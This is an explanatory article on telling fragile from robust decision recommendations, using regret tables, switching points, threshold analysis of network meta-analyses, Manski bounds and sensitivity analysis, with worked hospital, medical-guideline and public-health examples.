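# Fragile and Robust Recommendations: Testing Decisions Across Options and Plausible Models

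## Comparing options under more than one model

Decision analysis compares options by working out what each would lead to. This requires a model, a set of assumptions about how the situation behaves, and for most important decisions the evidence fits more than one. A recommendation is robust if the same option stays best, or close to best, under every model the evidence leaves plausible. It is fragile if another option is better by a margin that matters under at least one of those models. For example, if a patient has one of two illnesses and a doctor would prescribe the same drug for either, the recommendation is robust. If the drug cures one illness and worsens the other, prescribing it is fragile, even if the illness it cures is more likely.

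The term "fragile" comes from the economist Edward Leamer, who called a statistical inference fragile if minor changes in its assumptions can reverse it (*Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, 1983). The opposite is "sturdy", as in the title of Leamer's *Sturdy Econometrics* (1994), a collection of essays on telling the two apart.

### A rollout, a pilot, or neither

Suppose a hospital group has new scheduling software. It can install the software in every hospital (full rollout), try it in one hospital first (a pilot), or carry on as now (no rollout). Three models are plausible given the evidence. Under "works well", the software does what its designers hoped. Under "works weakly", it helps a little. Under "does harm", it makes things worse, and the damage grows with wider use. The analysts give these models weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, representing the probability that each is true.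 Payoffs are in arbitrary units of net benefit relative to the present situation.

| Option | Works well (0.7) | Works weakly (0.2) | Does harm (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 100 | 20 | −150 | 59 |
| Pilot | 40 | 15 | −20 | 29 |
| No rollout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the weighted average of each row, with each payoff multiplied by its model's weight. For full rollout that is 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × (−150) = 70 + 4 − 15 = 59. The pilot gets 28 + 3 − 2 = 29. An analyst who trusts the weights and cares about the average will recommend full rollout, since its average is about twice the pilot's.

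Decision theorists call this kind of table a state-consequence matrix. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Helgeson (2018) points out that formal decision theory mostly begins after someone has thought of the options, decided which contingencies matter and divided them into columns. Adding a fourth column or row could change the rest of the analysis.

### Two counterfactual questions

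People who argue about a decision often ask "what if?" without noticing that they are asking two different things.

One question is what another choice would have led to under the same model. Suppose the hospitals have gone ahead with full rollout and the system does harm. The loss is 150, whereas a pilot would have lost 20 and no rollout would have lost nothing. The answer comes from comparing the entries in a single column.

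The other question is which option we would recommend if a different model were true. To answer it, we find the best row in each column. If "does harm" were true, we would recommend no rollout. If "works weakly" were true, we would still recommend full rollout, though it beats the pilot by only 5.

The answers can differ. Under "does harm", a pilot would have turned out far better than full rollout, but nobody who knew that model to be true would recommend a pilot. The pilot comes second in all three columns, so nobody who was certain of any one model would choose it. Any case for the pilot comes from not knowing which model is true.

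Keeping the questions separate also guards against the common and unfair habit of judging a recommendation by its outcome alone. A loss of 150 doesn't show that the recommendation was a mistake, because the figure of 59 already includes a one-in-ten chance of that loss. To fault the recommendation, a critic has to show that the evidence at the time supported other weights or another model, or that choosing by the average was wrong for this kind of decision.

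### Regret

Regret puts the first question into numbers. It is an arithmetical difference and has nothing to do with how anyone feels:

regret of an option under a model = (highest payoff that any option has under that model) − (payoff of the option chosen under that model).

The regret measure goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) built a method of long-term planning on it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND. They describe it as how people in the future would compare the strategy their predecessors chose with the one those predecessors would have chosen with perfect foresight. In the example, the best payoffs in the three columns are 100, 20 and 0, and each entry's regret is the best payoff in its column minus that entry.

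| Option | Works well | Works weakly | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Pilot | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| No rollout | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Averaging these regrets with the same weights ranks the options in the same order as expected payoff. The average regrets are 15, 45 and 74, and each of them plus the expected payoff of its row equals 74, the weighted average of the best payoff in each column. Because that total is the same for every option, the option with the highest expected payoff always has the lowest average regret. Regret becomes informative when one looks at the columns separately.

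Regret also makes the definitions of robust and fragile exact. Let the margin be the smallest difference that anyone involved cares about. A recommendation is robust if the regret of its option stays within the margin under every plausible model, and fragile if the regret exceeds the margin under at least one. With a margin of 10, full rollout is fragile because its regret exceeds 10 under a single model. The other two options are also fragile, since the regret under "works well" is 60 for the pilot and 100 for no rollout. Usually no option is robust. Lempert and colleagues concede that planners rarely find a strategy that performs well in every plausible future.

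The definitions leave one thing open that can cause confusion. The plausible set can consist of models, as above, or of probability assignments over the models. Suppose everyone accepts the three columns, and the only dispute is whether the weights should be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15. The second set gives expected payoffs of 46.5, 26 and 0, so full rollout still has the best average. The same recommendation is then robust across the disputed weights and fragile across the models. Both statements are true, and anyone who uses either word should say which set they have in mind. (How far the weights could move before the best average changes is a further calculation; the value at which it changes is a switching point.)

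A variant, relative regret, divides the regret by the best payoff available under the model. Lempert and colleagues use it because falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. The pilot's relative regret is 0.6 under "works well" and 0.25 under "works weakly". Under "does harm", the best payoff is zero, so relative regret is undefined. The variant is therefore of little use when doing nothing has a payoff of zero and may be the best choice.

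### Doing nothing belongs in the table

Regret depends on which options are on the list. If we remove "no rollout", the best payoff under "does harm" becomes the pilot's −20. The pilot's regret there drops from 20 to 0, and that of full rollout from 150 to 130. The pilot would then look like the best choice under that model even though it harms patients, because the list omits the option of not running it.

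Leaving waiting off the list is the opposite error, and probably the more common one. People think of waiting as neutral, so they ask only whether the new option has been shown to work. The row of zeros can encourage this, but zero is a chosen baseline that means "no different from now", and the current situation may be quite bad. The regret table shows that hospitals that wait give up 100 under "works well".

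One remedy is to start by testing inaction. Helgeson describes a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, in which the first policy tested is to keep the existing system unchanged. The standard is a 95 percent chance of fully meeting water demand in any given year. The analysts worked backwards from that standard to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the existing reservoirs would miss it. They thus held doing nothing to the same standard as any plan to build, and it failed in the hotter and drier part of the range.

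Models suggest that waiting to introduce self-driving cars could lead to many more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared early and late introduction in 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. In one illustration, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. The difference of about half a million consists of deaths in ordinary crashes, which nobody would trace to the decision to wait.

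These scenarios date from 2017 and should not be read as estimates for today. Part of the gain comes from the assumption that the cars get safer faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra also warned that one crash could set off a public backlash and halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any delay, and placed the right answer somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Kalra's spouse ran a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that it had no influence on the work.) The agreement among the 500 scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, an analysis could not have found the harm from waiting without including waiting as a separate option.

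### Parameters, structure and values

Models can differ in several ways, and it makes a practical difference which.

People can agree on a model's structure and still be uncertain about its parameters, such as whether a harmful system would cause a loss of 150 or 300. They can also be uncertain about the structure itself, meaning which things influence which. If each hospital's problems stay in that hospital, the harm from a full rollout is roughly the harm from a pilot times the number of hospitals. But if a fault in one hospital's schedule disrupts the others, the organisation could learn very little about the full rollout from a pilot in one hospital, even if it went smoothly. Lempert and colleagues note that a computer can run through alternative parameters more easily than alternative structures. This tempts analysts to vary the parameters and leave the structure unchanged.

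When values are uncertain, people may agree completely on what would happen and still disagree on how good or bad it would be. Suppose a patients' association insists that harm to patients should count double. The −150 becomes −300, the −20 becomes −40, and the expected payoffs become 44, 27 and 0. Full rollout still has the best average, so a decision made on averages need not wait for this disagreement to be resolved. The arithmetic for full rollout is the same as in the case where the harm might really be 300. Better measurement can resolve that case by showing how much damage the system does, but it cannot settle how much a given amount of damage should count.

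All three kinds appear in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic by Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023). Sixteen groups contributed 17 models of a typical US county of about 100,000 people. Each group projected what would happen between May and November 2020 under four policies for non-essential workplaces: keep them closed throughout, reopen when cases fell below 5 percent of the peak, reopen two weeks after the peak, or reopen at once. The models differed in structure and numbers, and their projections were far apart. Even so, they mostly ranked the policies in the same order on the health measures, which the researchers had not expected. Staying closed ranked best and reopening at once ranked worst. In the combined projection, the median number of infections was 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed and 48,100 if they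 reopened at once.

When the researchers instead ranked the options by how many days workplaces stayed closed, the order reversed. Workplaces stayed closed for 184 days under continued closure, a median of 129 under the 5 percent rule, and 96 under the two-week rule. The researchers had thought that the 5 percent rule might avoid many of those days with little or no harm to health, but it did not. For a county official, the disagreement among the 16 modelling teams therefore mattered less than how many infections a day of open workplaces is worth, which none of the teams could answer.

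In the first round of this study, the teams disagreed even about how many days a workplace would be closed if it stayed closed throughout, because they had counted from different starting dates. The disagreement vanished after a discussion. Some of what looks like uncertainty about models is only a misunderstanding of the question, and checking for that first takes little effort. The researchers also compared their projections with 84 real counties that had kept their restrictions. The median county reported 48 deaths, against a projected median of 73 and a middle range of 12 to 228, which is a fair match for a forecast made so early. But this comparison tests only the projections for the option the counties took. Nobody saw what reopening would have done in the same counties, and later data cannot show it directly, so answers to the first counterfactual question always depend on a model.

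Analysts call severe uncertainty of these kinds deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the important quantities, and the value of the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough. Hospital managers who all accept the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 face ordinary uncertainty, but it becomes deep if half of them think the 0.1 should be 0.4 and no available evidence can settle it. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that expert advice based on a prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. He recommends working with many models and seeking solutions that hold up across them.

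### Uncertain forecasts and fragile recommendations

A recommendation is often robust even when the forecast behind it is uncertain, because the recommendation depends only on the differences between options.

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, projections of the number of cases varied so widely that people began to doubt whether the models were useful. *Essential information*, a study of how to control such outbreaks, coded and ran 37 published Ebola models with five possible interventions. The projected caseloads differed greatly, but the ranking of the interventions was fairly consistent. Reducing transmission at funerals and in the community were generally the two best options. An official could therefore have had good reason to start with funerals, even with no idea how many people would fall ill.

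That result holds for the set of models the researchers tried, which did not vary how well each intervention works, what it costs or how much money is available. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, varied these as well. The ranking then depended on the effectiveness of the interventions and the size of the budget as well as on the epidemic itself. A highly effective intervention may not be the best choice if it uses too much of the budget. The two papers are consistent, because a recommendation can be robust over one plausible set of models and fragile over a larger one. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless readers know what the analysts varied.

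A precise forecast can also support a fragile recommendation. If a ship's mast reaches 30.00 metres above the water, the ship might either pass under a bridge or make a two-day detour. The harbour office predicts a clearance of 30.05 metres, accurate to within 10 centimetres. Either recommendation is fragile despite this precision, because the detour wastes two days if the clearance is at the upper end of the range, and the ship loses its mast under the bridge if the clearance is at the lower end. For a ship with a 20-metre mast, a forecast that might be wrong by five metres would be good enough. Fragility depends on whether the forecast range includes a point at which the better option changes, and on how much is at stake on either side of that point.

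The last part of that sentence matters because a change of best option is sometimes trivial. When two policies are nearly equal, an official who picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. Suppose the pilot's payoff under "works weakly" were 21 instead of 15. The pilot would then beat full rollout in that column, and someone counting columns would report that full rollout is best under only one of the three models. But the regret of full rollout in that column would be 1, so it would be absurd to give that reversal the same importance as the one under "does harm", where the regret is 150. In the COVID-19 study, Shea and colleagues also traced some of the disagreements over ranking to chance, especially where two policies were very close or tied.

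### Four views of how to choose

Full rollout has the best average but also the largest possible loss, so people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about what the hospitals should do. Four views on this choice have serious defenders.

- The expected-value view is that one should weigh each model by its probability and choose the option with the best average.
- The cautious view is that one should guard against the worst case, by choosing the option whose lowest payoff is highest or the one whose largest regret is smallest.
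- The good-enough view is that one should set a standard and choose an option that meets it in most of the plausible futures, even if another option has a higher score in the likeliest of them (economists call choosing by a set standard "satisficing").
- The stakes view is that the number of models that have to agree on an option before one acts on it should rise with what there is to lose.

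## Finding the assumption that would change the recommendation

Under any of the four views, it helps to know which assumptions a recommendation depends on and how far each could change before another option became best. To find out, an analyst needs a rule for choosing the best option. The average payoff is the easiest to calculate, but the same steps work with the lowest payoff, the largest regret or a pass mark.

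### Switching points

The simplest method is to vary one assumption, hold the rest fixed, and solve for the value at which two options are equally good. In the rollout example, the obvious candidate is the probability of harm, which the analysts put at 0.1. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising this one means lowering the others. Suppose the analysts keep "works well" and "works weakly" in the ratio 7 to 2. If the software does no harm, full rollout then averages (7 × 100 + 2 × 20) ÷ 9 = 82.2, and the pilot averages (7 × 40 + 2 × 15) ÷ 9 = 34.4. With p for the probability of harm, the expected payoffs are:

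- full rollout: 82.2 × (1 − p) − 150 × p
- pilot: 34.4 × (1 − p) − 20 × p
- no rollout: 0

Full rollout and the pilot are equal when p is about 0.27, and the pilot and no rollout are equal when p is about 0.63. So full rollout is best below 0.27, the pilot is best from there to 0.63, and no rollout is best above that. (If the extra probability came entirely out of "works well", the lower switching point would be 0.26, so the choice of ratio hardly matters.)

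The hospitals therefore don't need an accurate estimate of p. Managers don't need to agree on whether it is 0.05 or 0.15, because full rollout has the best average either way. But if half of them think it is 0.4, the disagreement matters, because the pilot then averages 12.7 and full rollout averages −10.7.

The analysts can do the same for any other number in the table.

| Assumption | Value used | Value at which the pilot overtakes full rollout |
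|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Loss from full rollout if the software does harm | 150 | 450 |
| Benefit of full rollout if the software works well | 100 | 57 |

The loss would have to triple, and the benefit would have to fall by almost half. People who know the software and the hospitals need to judge whether any of these changes is plausible, because the calculation only shows which values are worth debating.

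Crossing a switching point makes the recommendation fragile only if the other option then leads by more than the margin. With a margin of 10, that happens once p passes 0.325. Switching points also depend on which options are considered. If the pilot were not an option, the hospitals would switch directly from full rollout to no rollout at a p of about 0.35.

### The smallest bias that changes the best treatment

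Medical guideline writers have the same problem with many more numbers. They often rely on network meta-analysis, a statistical method that pools trials of several treatments when each trial compared only a few of them. If some trials compared A with B and others compared B with C, the method also estimates how A compares with C. Any of the trials could be biased, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the writers want to know whether such bias could have changed which treatment ranked first.

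Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, put two questions to each comparison in the network: how large would the bias have to be to change the decision, and what would the new recommendation be? They found the answers by trial and error, changing one estimate in small steps and re-running the whole analysis each time. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, replaced the re-running with a formula. For one study and one rival to the best treatment,

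shift needed = − (lead of the best treatment over the rival) ÷ (change in that lead when the study's result rises by one unit).

In symbols, the shift in study m that puts treatment a level with the current best treatment k is

u = − E(d_k − d_a) ÷ (H_km − H_am),

where E(d_k − d_a) is the estimated difference in effect between the two treatments, and H_km is the amount by which the pooled estimate for treatment k moves when the result of study m rises by one unit. The analyst works this out for every rival. The positive and negative answers closest to zero are the two thresholds. Adding them to the study's reported result gives an interval, and the recommendation stays the same as long as the study's true result lies inside it. The rival that produced each threshold is the treatment that would take over at that end.

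Suppose drug A leads drug B by 0.10 and drug C by 0.40, and one study reported a result of 0.30. Raising that result by one unit would increase A's lead over B by 0.5 and reduce its lead over C by 0.2. A's lead over B would disappear if the result changed by −0.10 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2, and its lead over C would disappear if the result changed by −0.40 ÷ (−0.2) = +2. A therefore remains the recommendation for results between 0.10 and 2.30, with B replacing it below that range and C above it. A smaller error would change the recommendation if the study's result was too high than if it was too low.

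The formula works because each pooled estimate is a weighted sum of the study results, so a change in one result changes the estimate proportionally. This is only approximately true in models that let the real effect vary from study to study, because the weights then depend on how much it varies. Phillippo and colleagues keep the amount of variation fixed and recommend repeating the calculation with other plausible values.

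The simpler case compares six clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, using 14 studies. The results are log odds ratios of death, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of dying on one treatment and the odds on another. Zero means no difference, and a shift of 0.01 changes the odds by about 1 percent. Treatment 3 came out best. Only one study tested treatment 6, comparing it with treatment 3, and it found a log odds ratio of 0.01. A shift of 0.01 in that result would put treatment 6 first. Shifts of 0.06 and 0.14 in two other studies would put treatment 5 first. For half of the studies, no plausible bias would be large enough to change the recommendation.

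A 1 percent change can overturn this recommendation mostly because the leading treatments are nearly equal. Phillippo and colleagues suggest that guideline writers would probably recommend any of the three if cost and side effects did not separate them. Their formula can also include a margin, which is the smallest difference between treatments that matters. The analyst adds this margin to the lead before dividing. Treatment 6 has only the one study, so its estimated difference from treatment 3 changes by the same amount as that study's result. With a margin of 0.10, the result would have to shift by 0.11 instead of 0.01 to change the recommendation. The larger shift is the better one to judge, and whether a bias of that size is plausible depends on how the study was run.

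The other case is much larger, with 41 treatments for social anxiety and 100 studies that directly compare 84 pairs of them. Group cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour) combined with the antidepressant phenelzine came out best. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations because the studies used different symptom scales. The smallest threshold was 0.46 standard deviations, beyond which cognitive therapy would become the recommended treatment. Only five of the 84 comparisons had thresholds below 0.8, a common benchmark for a large effect. No threshold lay within the range that chance alone would make plausible.

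A bias of 0.46 is big but perhaps not unthinkable in trials where everyone knows who is getting therapy. So I would not call the recommendation safe on this evidence alone

 ; the five comparisons still need checking. The practical gain is that guideline writers can check five comparisons closely instead of 84.

Finding the assumption that would change a recommendation is different from grading the evidence. Many guideline bodies use GRADE to rate the evidence on each comparison as high, moderate, low or very low quality. Caldwell and colleagues compared these ratings with thresholds, the amounts of bias that would change the recommendation, in two networks, one on diets and one on drugs for osteoporosis. They found no relation between the two measures. In the diet network, low-fat diets came out best, with low-carbohydrate diets a close second, and a bias of about 1 kilogram in any of three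 comparisons would have reversed their order. The comparison between low-carbohydrate diets and the LEARN lifestyle programme had a low rating, but only a bias of 4.5 kilograms there would have changed the choice. Better trials of that pair would improve the estimate but almost certainly not change the recommendation.

The direction of a bias matters as well as its size. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019) looked at drugs to prevent migraine in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*. Their rule was to recommend every drug that prevented at least half a headache day a month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. Three drugs qualified. A shift of 0.09 days, or about two hours a month, in favor of a fourth option, propranolol or nadolol, would have added it to the list. But bias in drug trials usually makes the drug look better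 than it is, so correcting for it would move the result away from the threshold. Chance could still have produced an error of 0.09 days in either direction, so the recommendation remained sensitive to the small amount of evidence.

### Several assumptions at once

Testing one assumption at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. In the rollout example, full rollout stays ahead of the pilot, 35.8 to 23.6, when the probability of harm rises to 0.2. It also stays ahead, 44 to 27, when the losses from harm double for both options. But when both changes are made together, the pilot is ahead, with an average of 19.6 to full rollout's 5.8. The changes compound because the expected loss is the probability of harm times its size.

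The clot-drug network contains a more extreme case. One three-group study compared treatments 3 and 4 with treatment 1, so a flaw in the study would probably affect both estimates. Phillippo and colleagues calculated that if only the estimate for treatment 4 changed, its log odds ratio would have to shift by 5.28, an implausibly large amount, before treatment 5 became the best choice. When they allowed both estimates to change, shifts of 0.14 for treatment 3 and 0.02 for treatment 4 were enough.

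The contrast between 5.28 and 0.02 is a little misleading, though, because nearly all of the change comes from the shift of 0.14, which makes treatment 3 look worse than treatment 5. That shift alone would not have put treatment 5 first, because treatment 4 takes the lead once the estimate for treatment 3 has shifted by 0.12. The extra 0.02 makes treatment 4 look slightly worse, which lets treatment 5 come first. So the recommendation was already fragile to single shifts of 0.12 or less in this study. The one-at-a-time test missed how easily treatment 5 could be the replacement.

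Small biases can also add up across studies. The studies that compared treatments 1 and 2 each had little influence on the choice, but for the group as a whole, a correction of 0.14 in favour of treatment 2 would matter. Phillippo and colleagues thought a correction of that size might be plausible. To test a shared bias, one adds up the influence of all the studies concerned and divides the lead by the total. If some influences have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the recommendation is more robust than it appears from the separate tests.

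Psychological treatments for social anxiety may look more effective than they are, because patients always know they are receiving one. Phillippo and colleagues found that this bias would have to reach 1.54 standard deviations across all the psychological treatments to change the recommendation. A bias that large would mean that most of those treatments are harmful, which is hard to believe.

An analyst can plot which combinations of two assumptions leave the recommendation unchanged. The plot is hard to read with three assumptions and unreadable with more. Analysts therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the best choices are those whose assumptions would probably fail together, such as two that rest on results from the same badly run trial.

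### A robust recommendation from weak trials

*Psychological interventions for harmful gambling* (Megnin-Viggars, Mavranezouli and colleagues, 2026) pooled 52 randomised trials with 9,013 participants. It rated the trials as low or very low quality, mainly because they lacked blinding, reported randomisation poorly and had high dropout. Group CBT reduced the severity of gambling symptoms most, by 1.09 standard deviations more than no treatment (plausible range 0.44 to 1.75). Individual CBT came next among the treatments with clear evidence of benefit, at 0.56. A threshold analysis of symptom severity suggested that no plausible change in the evidence would alter the conclusions.

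An earlier version of the analysis informed *Gambling-related harms* (2025), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. NICE words its recommendations to show how strong or certain they are. Practitioners should "offer" group CBT, and should "offer" individual CBT to people who do not want a group or cannot join a suitable one. They should only "consider" motivational interviewing, which uses conversation to strengthen a person's commitment to change. The estimated effect of motivational interviewing was 0.30, and the plausible range included no effect.

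Poor trials can support a robust recommendation if the leading option is far enough ahead, as group CBT was. The robustness applies to the ranking, not to the size of the benefit. If lack of blinding had inflated the effect of every therapy by 0.5, group CBT would still come first, but with little more than half of its apparent benefit, and individual CBT would have almost none. Threshold analysis gives the size of bias that would change the recommendation, but it does not test whether any bias exists. Somebody then has to judge whether a bias that large is plausible. For group CBT, that judgement rests on trials that assigned only 121 people to it.

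The conclusion also covers only the options and outcomes in the analysis. Twelve-step group programmes had 11 participants, which the guideline treated as too few to consider a recommendation, so nobody has shown that group CBT is better than these programmes. The active treatments did about as well as usual care on how often people gambled, as opposed to how severe their symptoms were. Very little is known about long-term effects. People on a waiting list had symptoms 0.96 standard deviations worse than people given no treatment, which was part of the case for offering individual CBT when no group is available.

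Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard (2022), in *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, found that the same recommendation can be robust for one outcome and fragile for another. They studied ways of preventing accidents in homes with small children. The most intensive package, which combined education, low-cost or free equipment, fitting and a home inspection, ranked first both for getting families to have stair gates and for getting them to store household products safely. For stair gates, the recommendation was robust, and the package had a 97 percent chance of being the best. For safe storage, the chance was 37 percent, and a shift of 0.04 in the log odds ratio of one study would have put another package first. The ranking is therefore a much more reliable guide for a council that wants to prevent falls than for one that wants to prevent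 poisonings.

### Bounds for missing outcomes

High dropout is also a problem because nobody knows what happened to the people who left. When a trial in the gambling analysis reported results only for those who stayed, Megnin-Viggars and colleagues assumed that those who left had ended with the score they started with. They also ran the analysis without these people. Each approach relies on one guess about the missing outcomes.

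The economist Charles Manski proposed calculating the full range of results that the missing outcomes allow. Suppose researchers give treatment A to 200 people and treatment B to another 200, then lose touch with 40 people in each group. Each treatment's recovery rate would be lowest if none of its 40 missing people recovered and highest if all of them did.

| Treatment | Followed up | Recovered | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
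|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 | 96 | 48% | 68% |
| B | 160 of 200 | 80 | 40% | 60% |

Among the people followed up, A leads by 60 percent to 50 percent. If the missing people all failed to recover, A leads by 48 percent to 40 percent. Both of the usual guesses favour A, but the ranges overlap, so the data alone do not show which option is better. A could be as much as 28 percentage points better than B or 12 points worse.

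The bounds also give the point at which the recommendation would switch from A to B. B is better only if the recovery rate among its missing patients is more than 40 percentage points higher than among A's. That could happen if people left B because they felt well and left A because they felt worse, but it is unlikely if both groups left for similar reasons. Calling a few of the missing patients might be enough to tell which is the case.

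With less dropout, no assumption about the missing people is necessary. If the trial had lost only 10 people from each group and the recovery rates among the rest were the same, A's range would be 57 to 62 percent and B's would be 47.5 to 52.5 percent, so A would be better whatever had happened to the missing people. A lead of 60 to 50 percent among the people who remain is safe in this way as long as less than about 9 percent of each group is missing. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them, and they can only be calculated for an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. For an outcome such as cost, which has no natural maximum, the analyst has to assume one.

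The ranges become much wider when patients choose their own treatment. Suppose 500 people choose A and 300 of them recover, while another 500 choose B and 250 recover. We don't know how either group would have done on the other treatment. If all 1,000 had taken A, anywhere from 300 to 800 might have recovered, and if all had taken B, anywhere from 250 to 750. The difference could be as much as 55 percentage points in favour of A or 45 in favour of B. Without further assumptions, no amount of data like these can show which treatment would be better if everyone took it. Randomisation helps because it makes the results of the people on A a fair guide to how the people on B would have done on A, and vice versa. Without randomisation, Manski adds assumptions one at a time and looks at how much each narrows the range, so that readers can tell which assumption the conclusion depends on.

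### What drives the forecast and what drives the choice

Large models can have dozens of uncertain inputs, too many to test in every combination by hand. Global sensitivity analysis varies them all at once and measures how much each contributes to the spread of the results. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, use a common version. They draw many random combinations of inputs and run the model on each. They then sort the runs into groups by the value of one input and average the result within each group. If the averages differ a lot, the input matters. Its share of the variance is

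S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) ÷ Var(Y),

where Y is the result, X_i is the input, and E[Y | X_i] is the average result for a given value of that input. A similar formula for pairs measures how much two inputs add by acting together, beyond what each does separately. The probability and the size of harm in the rollout example are such a pair, and testing one at a time would miss their joint effect.

An input can account for a high share of the variance in a forecast without mattering to the decision. Suppose the hospitals want to forecast their total benefit next year. The severity of the winter could add anything from −200 to 200 to it, and the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, with all values in each range equally likely. For full rollout, the winter then accounts for about 95 percent of the variance in the forecast and the probability of harm for about 5 percent. But a better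 weather forecast would not help the hospitals choose, because the winter adds the same amount to every option and so can't change which one is best. The best option does change when the probability of harm crosses 0.27, which is well inside its range.

The remedy is to analyse the difference between two options instead of the forecast for one. The winter then cancels out, and the probability of harm accounts for all of the variance in the difference. Kozlova and colleagues include the choices themselves among the inputs, which can reveal the same thing. An uncertain input can change the ranking of the options only if its effect depends on the option chosen. That dependence appears as a joint effect of the input and the choice, which is zero for the winter.

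Even the variance of the difference can be a misleading guide, because a lead can vary a great deal without ever disappearing. Suppose the benefit of full rollout under "works well" ranges from 60 to 140. With everything else as in the original table, full rollout's lead over the pilot ranges from 2 to 58. If instead the probability of harm ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, the lead falls from 30 to −6. The benefit has the larger effect on the lead, but only the probability of harm reverses it, at about 0.27. An analyst therefore has to check where the lead changes sign as well as how much it varies. With many inputs, a computer can search for the combinations that make an option fail, a technique called scenario discovery. Calculating the value of information then shows whether the probability of harm is worth measuring before choosing. That value depends on how likely a measurement is to move the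 estimate past 0.27 and how much the hospitals would gain by switching.

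## The expected-value view: weigh the models and choose the best average

People who hold the expected-value view would install the scheduling software in every hospital. Full rollout loses 150 if the software does harm, but the average of 59 already includes that loss, with a weight of 0.1. They don't see the fragility of the recommendation as a reason to count the loss again.

The philosopher John Broome defends this view even for climate policy, where the evidence does not fix a single probability for each outcome. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote his advice to keep to expected value, because it is well founded, and "do your best with probabilities and values". In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), Broome allows that there are genuine reasons to doubt expected value theory but thinks it nearer the truth than its rivals.

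The older version of the theory averages how good the outcomes are, while the modern version averages their utility, a scale that can allow for a dislike of risk. If hospitals dread large losses, the analysts can convert each payoff to utility before averaging, so that a loss of 150 counts for more than ten losses of 15.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two kinds of argument for expected utility. According to the first, someone who makes many similar choices will do best in the long run by taking the best average each time. This is a good argument for an insurer but a weak one for a choice made only once. The second kind appeals to consistency and applies to single choices too.

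### The argument from consistency

Savage, who introduced the regret measure, set out six conditions on a person's preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In plain words:

- The person can compare any two options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If two options have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result makes no difference to the choice between them. This is the sure-thing principle.
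- The ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the circumstances in which they occur.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- The person is not indifferent between all options.
- A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, leaves a clear preference unchanged.

Savage proved that anyone who meets all six conditions chooses as if by expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the person's choices match a single set of probabilities and a scale of utilities, and they always prefer the option with the highest average utility under those probabilities, even if they never calculate it. The conditions don't require known frequencies, so Broome (2012), in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, can apply them where there are no objective probabilities.

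Most of the dispute is about the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann quote Savage's example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. In the rollout example, suppose that full rollout and the pilot both lost 20 if the software did harm. The hospitals should then choose between them using only the other two columns, and their choice should stay the same if the shared loss were 500.

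Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break the principle and that many people find sensible. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a ticket that pays $10 on black to one that pays $10 on red. They also prefer a ticket that pays $10 on red or yellow to one that pays $10 on black or yellow. In both cases, they choose the ticket whose chance of paying they know. But the two pairs differ only in what the tickets pay on yellow, which is nothing for both tickets in the first pair and $10 for both in the second. No probability of red fits both choices, since the first implies that red is less likely than black and the second that it is more likely.

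*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows how such a person can lose money. Suppose the person values each ticket by its average payout under the least favourable mix of balls. The black-or-yellow ticket is then worth $3.33 and the red-or-yellow ticket $6.67. A dealer offers the black-or-yellow ticket free or, for ten cents, a ticket that pays on yellow and on either red or black, which the holder chooses after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The person plans to choose red and pays the ten cents. The dealer then announces that the ball is not yellow. The chance of black is now at least a third, while the chance of red could be zero, so the person chooses black. The person has therefore paid ten cents for the black-or-yellow ticket, which the dealer had offered free.

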